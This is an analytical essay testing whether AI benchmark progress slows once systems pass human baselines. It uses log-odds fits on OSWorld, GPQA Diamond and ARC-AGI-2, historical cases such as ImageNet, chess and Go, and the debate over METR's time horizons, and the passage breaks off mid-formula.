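If AI progress slows at human level, it should slow there even on tests with many harder, valid tasks left to solve. Three benchmarks come close to meeting that condition: OSWorld, where people scored 72.4%; GPQA Diamond, where experts scored between 65% and 81%, depending on the source; and ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scored between 60% and 75%. AI systems have passed people on all three since late 2024, and the top AI scores are now between 90% and 96%.

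### A test for a bend

To look for a bend, an analyst can convert the record scores to log-odds and fit two straight lines that meet on the date when the record first reached the human baseline. If t is the number of months since that date (negative for earlier records), the fit is

log-odds = k + r₁ · min(0, t) + r₂ · max(0, t)

Here r₁ is the monthly rate of progress before the crossing and r₂ the rate after it. If r₂ is much smaller than r₁, progress slowed.

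A single fit at the human baseline is weak evidence, because a record tends to jump past any given score and then often stays flat for a while. A slowdown can therefore appear at any score, so the analyst needs to repeat the fit at scores well below and well above the baseline. If human level is a barrier, the slowdown should be larger at the baseline than at the other scores. The analyst also needs to repeat the fit with a different ceiling, since a wrong ceiling can create a false slowdown or hide a real one.

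The explanations make different predictions about where the rate should fall.

| Explanation | Where progress in log-odds should slow |
| --- | --- |
| Percentage scale | Nowhere |
| Faulty questions | Near the ceiling, wherever people score, and nowhere once the ceiling is right |
| Mix of tasks | At a different score on each test, unrelated to the human baseline |
| Barrier at human level | At the human baseline on test after test |
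| General slowdown in AI | At about the same date on every test, whatever the scores |

The method's main weakness is its data. A benchmark rarely has more than a dozen record scores, and the set-up often changes between them, with a new version of the test, a better harness, or more attempts per task. The rates below come from ordinary least-squares fits to published scores, which can detect only large changes.

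### OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether AI systems can do everyday tasks on a Linux computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that people completed 72.36% of the 369 tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. In July 2025, the same team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, with an official leaderboard of results that the team checks itself. The following records come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of that leaderboard from August 2026.

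| Date | System | Score | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July 2025 | GTA1 with o3 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| 31 July 2025 | Agent S2.5 with o3 | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| 4 August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 0.44 |
| 3 October 2025 | GTA1 with GPT-5 | 63.4% | 0.55 |
| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts | 69.9% | 0.84 |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | 72.6% | 0.97 |
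| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 1.07 |
| 17 April 2026 | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 1.28 |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | 1.41 |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | 1.63 |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 2.22 |

The record crossed the human baseline on 11 December 2025. The next table gives the fitted rates for that date and for two comparison scores, with a ceiling of 100%.

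| Score at which the rate may change | Date crossed | Log-odds per month before | Log-odds per month after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 4 October 2025 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 72.4% (people) | 11 December 2025 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 20 April 2026 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Progress was slightly faster after the systems passed the human baseline than before. The only slowdown in the table is small and occurs at 65%, below the human score. With a ceiling of 95%, the speed-up looks larger, with a rate of 0.12 below the human baseline and 0.21 above it.

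The difference between the two rates at the human baseline has a standard error of about 0.07, so even a halving of the rate would have been hard to tell from noise. The fit shows no sign of a bend at human level, but it couldn't have ruled out a moderate one.

The same data show how easily a temporary slowdown can be mistaken for a lasting one. Between 4 October and 25 February, the record rose from 69.9% to 74.5%, with the human score almost exactly in the middle of that range. A chart drawn in February would have shown a steep climb that flattened at human level. In log-odds, the record rose by 0.05 a month during that period, then by 0.23 a month over the next five months.

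Most of that plateau disappears if results from multiple attempts per task are left out. Agent S3 set the October record by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. With one attempt, it scored 62.6%. The single-attempt record rose from 63.4% in October to 67.1% in December and 74.5% in February, or about 0.11 log-odds units a month.

The board also ranks models that work without coding tools or extra descriptions of the screen. The top score among these was 43.9% in July 2025, 72.1% in March 2026 (almost exactly the human score) and 86.0% in August 2026. This is a rise of 0.16 units a month up to human level and 0.18 beyond it.

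Epoch AI inspected every OSWorld task and found that about 10% have serious errors. In one, the system must calculate a price, but the answer it is checked against is wrong. In another, the system must find rental cars from "the 10th to the 11th" but passes only if it sets the time to noon. Others are too lenient. For example, a system told to zoom out "a little bit" passes no matter how far it zooms out.

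The test also changes over time. The July 2025 update altered most of the instructions, and the team had changed roughly another 10% by the time of Epoch's review. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, so these tasks can become harder or stop working. All the records in the table were set after the July update, so that update can't explain their rise, but later repairs may have made the test a little easier.

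College students set the human baseline in 2024, before the tasks were repaired. Some of the tasks were broken or badly worded, and many of the students didn't know the software. A new group would probably do better on today's version. If the true baseline is nearer 80%, the last row of the table is the relevant one, and it shows that progress sped up.

Epoch also points out that a system can do about 15% of the tasks using only a command-line terminal, and much of another 30% by writing short programs. A score above 72% therefore doesn't show that a system handles menus and buttons better than a student does. Some systems passed the human baseline by using the terminal or writing programs where few people would.

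OSWorld scores may soon flatten for a different reason, its faulty tasks. If a competent system failed every faulty task, its maximum score would be about 90%, which is already the record. The lenient tasks raise that limit somewhat, but if scores stay between 90% and 95% over the coming year, the faulty tasks would be enough to explain it.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has the widest range of human baselines. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* quotes the full GPQA set's figure for PhD-level experts, which is 65%, or 74% after adjusting for flawed questions. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* lists two figures for the Diamond questions themselves, 69.7% from experts OpenAI recruited and 81.2% from the original GPQA paper.

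The 81.2% is odd because the usual account of how the Diamond questions were chosen implies a score of 100% for the expert validators. The selection must have kept some questions that they got wrong. The selection also lowered the listed non-expert score to 21.9%, which is worse than guessing. The 81.2% is still likely too high an estimate for new experts, and the 69.7% is probably the fairest of the four.

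The blog post *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) collects Epoch AI's results for OpenAI's models. Epoch ran each model 16 times, with a standard error of around 2 points. The table adds GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% from Artificial Analysis and leaves out GPT-3.5, whose 28% is too close to guessing to convert reliably. The floor is 25% and the ceiling is 100%.

| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds |
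| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 36% | −1.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 49% | −0.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 62% | 0.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76% | 0.8 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 77% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 88% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | 3.0 |

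The expert figures of 65%, 69.7% and 74% all fall between the scores of o1-mini and o1. OpenAI's models therefore passed all three at the same time, with o1, and the test gives the same result whichever one is used. OpenAI's models passed 81.2% eight months later, with GPT-5.

| Score at which the rate may change | Date crossed | Log-odds per month before | Log-odds per month after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
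| 45% | August 2024 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 65%, 69.7% or 74% (experts) | December 2024 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 81.2% (experts) | August 2025 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 90% | December 2025 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The rate hardly changes at any of these scores. On an ordinary chart, the line visibly flattens after 2024, rising 40 points in the 21 months before o1's result and 20 in the 21 months after it. In log-odds, the rate is about the same in both periods. With a ceiling of 98%, progress speeds up after the first crossing, from 0.11 to 0.15.

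This is better evidence than OSWorld provides. The standard error on the difference is about 0.03 at the December 2024 crossing, so a halving of the rate would be almost two standard errors away. The data don't rule out a small slowdown.

Progress was uneven before the models passed the experts. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, log-odds rose by only 0.06 a month. Then, with OpenAI's first reasoning models, scores jumped from 49% to 76% in four months, passing most of the expert figures. The average rate before the crossing combines that slow stretch with the jump. Progress after the crossing was twice as fast as in the slow stretch alone.

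The series covers only one company's models, so it doesn't always show the record score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reportedly scored 93% in November 2025, when OpenAI's best score was 88%. The last score in the series also comes from a different evaluator. That matters less here than on most tests, because Epoch AI found no significant differences between its own GPQA Diamond results and those that eight developers had published or endorsed.

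Astra's 96.3% is higher than several estimates of the ceiling. The logistic curve that Krakauer fitted to earlier records levelled off at 92%. LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark information, cites an Epoch estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If a competent system lost the point on all of those questions, the ceiling would also be 92%.

An 8% share is about 16 of the 198 questions, and Astra missed only about seven questions. If the estimate is right, Astra must have matched the official answer on more than half of the faulty ones. It could have done so without cheating if many of them are merely ambiguous, and matching the key on half of the faulty questions would put the ceiling at 96%. Astra may also have memorised answers, because the questions have been public since 2023, or fewer than 8% may be invalid. In any of these cases, the last few points are very weak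 evidence of scientific ability.

Top scores on GPQA Diamond have plateaued at around 95%, which is 14 points above the highest expert figure and about 30 above the lowest. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the three best models of early September 2026 between 94.7% and 95.45%, a gap of less than two questions, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

### ARC-AGI-2

Reported human averages on ARC-AGI-2 range from about 60% to 75%. Chollet and colleagues got the 75% figure by averaging over puzzles. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a success rate of 62% over 13,405 attempts.

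Reported records rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 73% and then 85% in February 2026, and reached 92.5% in July. The first February record was just below the highest of the human averages and the second was 10 points above it, so systems didn't stall at the level of the average person.

It is harder to say whether they slowed down afterwards. The four scores in log-odds are −3.5, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.5. If AI passed people at the 73% result, log-odds rose by 0.50 a month before it and 0.30 a month after it. This is the only one of the three benchmarks on which progress appears to slow after AI passes people.

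The series starts near the floor, though, where log-odds exaggerate the rise if the true curve is Gompertz. On a Gompertz curve, −log(−log p) rises steadily with ability. It rose by 0.27 a month before the 73% result and 0.28 a month after it, so there is no slowdown on that scale.

The slowdown reappears if the human average is 75%. The 85% result then marks the crossing, and the Gompertz rate is 0.34 before it and 0.15 after. Whether progress slowed therefore depends on the choice of human average and curve. The finding also rests on only five months, from February to July, and on four headline scores whose set-ups may have differed. ARC-AGI-2 is good evidence against a hard stop at the average human level, but it is poor evidence about subtler effects such as a slowdown.

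### Cases that levelled off near people

Scores on some benchmarks, including WiC and the Visual Question Answering Challenge, do flatten close to the human level. On WiC, the five best systems ended just below people. On the Visual Question Answering Challenge, which asks open-ended questions about images, the best system of 2022 scored 84.3% and people scored about 80%, according to Stanford HAI.

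It is unclear whether visual question answering supports the idea of a human-level barrier. About 16 points remained, but Vendrow and colleagues removed more than half of the questions they checked from VQA v2.0, a benchmark of this type. With that many doubtful questions, nobody can say how many of the 16 points a better system could have won.

ImageNet is the strongest historical case for a slowdown. In its annual contest, a system made five guesses about what each photograph showed and was marked correct if any of them was right. The best system's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

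AI Impacts compared these results with two levels of human skill. Five untrained people took the test with no time limit and had a median accuracy of 81%. The better of two trained annotators practised on a few hundred photographs, then scored 94.9% on a sample of 1,500. AI systems passed the first level in 2012 and the second in 2015.

In log-odds, accuracy rose by 0.39 units a year from 2010 to 2012 and by 0.45 a year from 2012 to 2015. Passing untrained people made no visible difference to the rate of progress. AI Impacts reports that after the systems passed the trained annotator, progress continued to 2020 but more slowly. It doesn't give a 2020 score, so the size of the slowdown is unclear.

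The slowdown on ImageNet happened where a human-level barrier predicts it, but by then models had less than 5% of the test left to get right. With so little left, a small share of wrong labels, or of photographs with several objects in them, would have the same effect. The human annotator's errors included some of those photographs, so the human score must be close to the highest score the test allows, and ImageNet results can't show which explanation is right.

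Forecasting would be a more revealing case. Neither people nor AI systems can look up the answer to a question about the future. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

Nobody knows the best possible score on a forecasting test. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The ideal forecaster says 70% and gets an average Brier score of 0.21, which is only 0.04 better than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing gets by saying 50%. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes, AI systems will level off near them too, and it will look like a barrier at human level.

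ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with top human forecasters on questions about future events. In October 2025, the humans were still ahead, but the gap was narrowing. Progress had not stalled by then, and results from a year ago can't show whether it has stalled since. Testing for a stall at human level would require dated results on comparable questions from before and after a model matched the top forecasters.

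### What studies of many benchmarks have measured

No published study appears to have tested, across many benchmarks, whether the rate of progress changes at the human baseline. Several have come close, but each leaves out something necessary for such a test.

The largest is by Simon Ott and colleagues, who gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. For the 654 with enough data, they used a clustering program to sort 1,079 progress curves by shape. (A benchmark can have several curves, one for each way of scoring it.)

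| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

The second row covers about a third of the curves, but it should cover most of them if benchmarks normally flatten. However, many of these benchmarks were still young, and some of the steadily growing curves may have flattened since the data ended in 2022.

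The study doesn't show at what scores progress flattened, because Ott and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from its own lowest result to its own highest before sorting them. After rescaling, a curve that stopped at 60% and one that stopped at 99% look identical. The researchers explain that most benchmarks lack reliable floors and ceilings, including expert human scores. They also estimate that the website Papers With Code, their source, captured only about a third of the papers that set records, and missing records can make steady growth look like a plateau with a jump at the end.

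In their account, a curve can flatten because the technology stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or the test left no room for higher scores. Their example of steady growth is ImageNet, where AI Impacts saw slower progress after 2015. Both descriptions can be right, because scores can keep rising at a slower rate.

The saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues also can't support this test, because it leaves out human baselines and uses only one snapshot per benchmark. They leave the task of distinguishing lasting saturation from temporary plateaus to future work. A February 2026 snapshot of OSWorld, for example, would have shown its plateau in the winter of 2025 but not the climb that followed.

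Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* looks for changes in the speed of progress using four measures of ability that combine or extend many tests. This method is well suited to finding a general slowdown or speed-up, but it compares dates, so it would detect a change in speed at human level only if AI systems had reached that level on most tests at the same time.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has come closest. It added groups of people to the common scale that Ho and colleagues built for AI models and benchmarks, treating each group as another model. The groups scored as follows on technical and scientific tests.

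| Group | Position on the scale | When the best AI systems passed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled people from outside the field | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | Not yet (GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81) |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Not yet |

The gaps between the first three groups are almost equal, at about one unit each. AI systems took a little over a year to cover the first gap and between one and two years to cover the second. These dates are too coarse to show whether progress was steady or slowed somewhat. The Lab extends the trend in a straight line and expects AI to reach top performers around October 2027. This forecast assumes that progress stays steady, so it isn't evidence against a slowdown.

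The human positions are also uncertain. Most groups' positions are based on only two to four scores, and the order of the groups depends on which tests are included. The Lab dropped 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests that people find easy and AI systems have found hard. When it put them back, average people ranked above the experts, because nobody had given average people the hard science tests.

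Some of the data for a better study already exist. The study would need dated records, a human baseline with its margin of error, and an audited ceiling for each of several dozen benchmarks. It would run the same fit at the human score and at other scores on each benchmark. Ten records on a single benchmark can't reveal a modest slowdown, but thirty such benchmarks probably could if their human baselines vary widely enough to distinguish a slowdown at human level from one near the top of the scale.

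## What happened on scales with no top score

AI systems were still well below 100% when they passed human scores on OSWorld, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, but by the summer of 2026 they had closed most of that gap. Ratings, speed-up factors and task lengths have no maximum, so if progress on one of these scales slows at human level, a 100% limit can't be the cause.

A test can run out of hard tasks even if its scale has no top score, and equal gains in score may not mean equal gains in ability. METR's time horizon, the best-known open-ended measure of AI progress, has both problems.

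### Chess

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, which depend only on results against other rated players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Elo ratings follow the same logistic curve, with rating differences in place of log-odds. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%, and every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

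AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human beginners at about 800 and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, already played at roughly beginner level, though the rating behind that claim comes from a book that gives no source for it. In 2006, a program called Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, against a best of 2851 for Garry Kasparov, the top-rated person up to then. Computers therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. (IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.)

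The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play one another. Its list began in 1984 at a rating of 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The table combines that figure with later records and adds each program's expected score against a player rated 2851.

| Year | Best program's rating | Expected score against a player rated 2851 |
| --- | --- | --- |
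| 1984 | 1631 | 0.1% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 57% |
| 2020 | 3558 | 98.3% |
| 2023 | 3610 | 98.7% |

Chess programs' ratings rose by about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and by about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, a modest slowdown at most. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) treats the rise in ratings from 1984 to 2018 as linear and finds only one notable jump, in 2008, worth about four years of ordinary progress. On a chart capped at 100%, progress would seem to stop soon after the programs passed Kasparov.

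Part of that jump came from faster computers. The Swedish association upgraded some of its machines at about the time it added a new version of Rybka, and the upgrade may account for 120 points. Without those points, the rate after 2006 would be only 38 points a year. But faster hardware also helped the earlier programs, as processor speeds rose from 4 MHz for the 1984 leader to 1,200 MHz for the programs of the mid-2000s. Removing the hardware gain from the later period alone would exaggerate the slowdown.

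A larger slowdown came after 2020. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists the program Lc0 0.29.0 first at 3610, only 52 points above the record of July 2020. Lc0 had played just 297 games, so its rating has a margin of error of perhaps 30 or 40 points, but the record was clearly rising more slowly than before. The slowdown happened about 700 points above the best human, so human level is unlikely to have caused it. The cause may be chess itself. Elo ratings have no maximum, but two programs that rarely make mistakes will mostly draw, and draws keep their ratings close together.

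Programs on the Swedish list mostly play other programs, so the comparison with human ratings is approximate. An error of 100 points would move the date when programs passed the human level by about two years, which wouldn't change the conclusion much.

### Go

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that computers took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman in Go. Programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and in May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. By October, a later version, AlphaGo Zero, had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

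Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated four versions of AlphaGo in a tournament between programs.

| Version | Result against people | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 of 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017 | 4,858 |
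| AlphaGo Zero | None, but beat Master in October 2017 | 5,185 |

The World Economic Forum (2017) gave Ke Jie's rating as about 3,700. If that figure is on the same scale as DeepMind's, which is doubtful, the best human was about level with AlphaGo Lee. The record rose by about 120 points a month up to AlphaGo Lee and about 110 a month from then to Master. The rise then slowed to about 36 a month, but by then the record was more than 1,000 points above Ke Jie's rating. The data cover only four versions from one company, and the match dates only roughly indicate when each version was ready.

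AlphaGo Zero also went through the whole human range in a single training run. It started with random moves and passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Silver and colleagues describe its learning as smooth throughout. A larger version trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The gains per day were therefore much smaller later, as expected in a long training run, but progress didn't stall at the level of the best human players.

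Neither Go nor chess is a close match for language models. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, and *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Both games also have clear rules for who wins, so a program can find out that a move was good even if no person would have played it. The game records count against the idea that all AI progress slows at human level, but they don't show whether it slows for systems that learn mainly from human text.

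### Faster code and expert preferences

In one open-ended test, Anthropic gives its Claude language models some code to speed up. The score is the speed-up factor, so code that runs in a quarter of the time scores 4x. Anthropic reports that its models' scores rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

The models' speed-up rose from 3x to 52x, which is about 4.1 doublings, and about 3.7 of those came after the models had passed the human reference point of 4x. If the speed-up grew at a steady rate, they passed that point in about June 2025. A chart of the same results as a share of running time removed would flatten above the human score, because a 3x speed-up removes 67% of the time, 4x removes 75% and 52x removes 98%.

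These figures are self-reported, and scores from only two dates can't show whether the pace changed. The human baseline of 4x is also weak, because a person given several days would probably achieve a larger speed-up. Hardware also limits how fast any program can run. Still, a language model's score rose to 13 times the human reference figure in less than a year, which is hard to reconcile with a firm barrier near that figure.

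GDPval tests a wider range of work. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* describes it as a benchmark in which experts from different industries design tasks meant to represent the US economy, and other experts say whether they prefer the AI's work or a person's. The score is a percentage, but parity with people is 50%, so the 100% maximum can't explain a slowdown at parity.

The judges could still cause a slowdown in scores. If experts can't recognise work better than their own, they may choose between two good answers almost at random, and the AI's win rate could flatten even though its work keeps improving. GDPval is therefore well suited to detecting a stall just below human level, but less suited to measuring how far a system has risen above it.

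### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The index uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed to place models and benchmarks on one scale. When models reach the top of an old benchmark, harder ones can still distinguish between them, so the index can keep rising.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That pace has since held. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

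Epoch's index has no human baseline. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that Epoch doesn't tie ability to any outside quantity that people can interpret. This allows the index to combine many different tests, but it also means that a score of 150 is meaningful only in relation to other models' scores. To add a human baseline, Epoch would need the same groups of people to take many of the benchmarks, but most benchmarks have been taken by a different group or by no one.

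General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's rough estimate of where people fall on this kind of scale suggests that AI passed experts in their own fields in 2025. If that is about right, the index rose as fast in the following year as in the year before, whereas a barrier at expert level would have slowed it. The human positions are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion. A point at 160 may also represent less real progress than a point at 130, because the size of a point depends on the logistic formula and on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

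### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures AI ability by the time a task takes a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian describe its current set of 228 tasks, most of them in software. Engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average that suits quantities spread over a wide range). For the 29% of tasks without usable times, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's figure.

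AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each system, METR fits

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. α is higher for more able systems, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At the time horizon, p is 50%, so log₂(horizon) equals α/β. The formula does not include the time the AI takes.

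A system with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure is less impressive than it may sound. If the system's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, they rise from even at 12 hours to four to one, or 80% success, at about three hours.

METR's horizons fall close to a straight line when plotted on a log scale against release dates. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January 2026 update, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since given estimates closer to four months.

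METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take humans, so no single point on it marks "human level." An engineer with a week might finish both a two-minute task and a 30-hour one, but with only an hour, the same engineer couldn't finish the longer task. A person's horizon therefore depends mostly on the time allowed. A human-level barrier could still appear as a bend in METR's line, but there is no human score at which to look for it, so the chart is better suited to testing for a general slowdown.

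### An S-curve with its turning point in 2025

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that a slowdown fits METR's data at least as well as exponential growth. They used METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the level at which the curve settles, and δ₁ and δ₂ set its steepness and position. The best fit had its turning point on 6 June 2025, after which the horizon still grows but gains fewer minutes each month. METR had also tried an S-curve and found a turning point far in the future.

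The difference probably comes from how each side measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which gives the strongest models nearly all the influence. If a curve predicts 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 144 minutes for one whose horizon is 160, the squared errors are 16 and 256. The 10% miss on the strong model then counts 16 times as much as the factor-of-two miss on the weak one. In logarithms, the miss on the weak model counts about 43 times as much as the miss on the strong one.

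Fitting the horizon directly makes the turning point depend on a handful of models from 2024 and 2025, and hardly at all on the long earlier record. That isn't a mistake, since someone who wants to predict the length of the next model's tasks in hours might reasonably care most about recent models.

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for the slowdown. Their two-part model separates the basic ability of a language model from the gain it gets from training in step-by-step reasoning:

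horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base part and the reasoning part each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning. In the fitted version, growth in the base part peaks in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and growth in the reasoning part peaks in June 2026. On this account, the line stayed straight because gains from reasoning sped up as the older improvements slowed, and it will level off unless someone finds another advance of similar size.

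The idea is plausible, but the mathematics supports it less than it first appears to. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows roughly exponentially and then levels off. But the percentage growth rate of such a product can only fall, because each S-curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, whereas METR's estimates suggest faster growth since 2024. The fitted version can speed up because of the "1 +" in its formula, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

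Their paper compares five curves by mean squared error but doesn't state the unit. The last column shows the typical errors if the horizons are in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | Horizons | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
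| Two-part model with flexible curves | Success on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has clearly the smallest error, but it is the only model that was fitted to make this error small, and it has three parameters to METR's two. The last row shows how misleading the comparison can be. When γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials is almost an ordinary exponential like METR's, so it should be able to fit about as well. Its error is more than eight times METR's, which must come from how it was fitted and not from its shape.

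Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted in different ways, and they note that they tested each curve on the data used to fit it. They also say that the multiplication in the two-part model needs much more validation and that two components leave out other sources of progress. They say they aim to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

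### Later measurements and Alexander's reply

The single S-curve soon failed to fit new results. A logistic curve reaches half its final level at its turning point, and GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's turning point. If the curve passes near GPT-5, its final level can't be much more than twice GPT-5's time horizon. METR's January update put that horizon at about 3.6 hours, so the curve should level off below roughly 7 hours. This is only an estimate, because Ge and colleagues used an earlier set of tasks. METR then estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

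METR's estimates for strong models are uncertain, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20%. An error of that size is too small to bring 12 hours down to 7.

The two-part model is harder to rule out, because its forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and only then levels off. Both forecasts were too low in early 2026, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3.6 hours gives only about 6.5 hours by February. But the model's main claim is that growth will fade after July as reasoning matures, and METR's chart has no measurements from that period.

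In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the failure of the single curve as one example of a broader problem with forecasting. He accepts that every exponential trend must end eventually, but objects that forecasters tend to expect the end around the time they make their forecasts. His other examples are forecasts that solar power installation was about to level off, which were wrong year after year, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilize.

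Alexander proposes using Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands. Under this law, a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has run for T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. The AI trend is seven years old, counting from 2019, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

That number depends heavily on what counts as the trend. If reasoning training is a separate technology, as Ge and colleagues suppose, the relevant trend began in September 2024 and was less than two years old. The same formula then gives a chance of more than 50%. Alexander's own example of airspeed records fits their model fairly well. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved and then reached a limit, and the record kept rising only as long as a new kind of engine arrived in time. The two sides therefore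 disagree mainly about whether to expect another advance, which no one can determine by fitting a curve to past horizons.

His list of failed forecasts is also biased, because he picked it to show forecasters who predicted the end of a trend too early. The list is a good reason to distrust an S-curve fitted to a trend that is still rising, but it doesn't show how often such trends continue.

Neither argument depends on human level. A slowdown that began in mid-2025 would be general and should have appeared on other tests at about the same time. It didn't appear in OpenAI's GPQA Diamond scores or in Epoch's index.

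### Are all doublings equal?

Both METR and its critics draw conclusions from the shape of the horizon curve, but a doubling from 4 minutes to 8 may not represent the same gain in ability as a doubling from 4 hours to 8. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined this in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AI systems.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) in METR's formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. They found that it is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

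If ability rises at a rate r, the number of doublings per year is

r / f′

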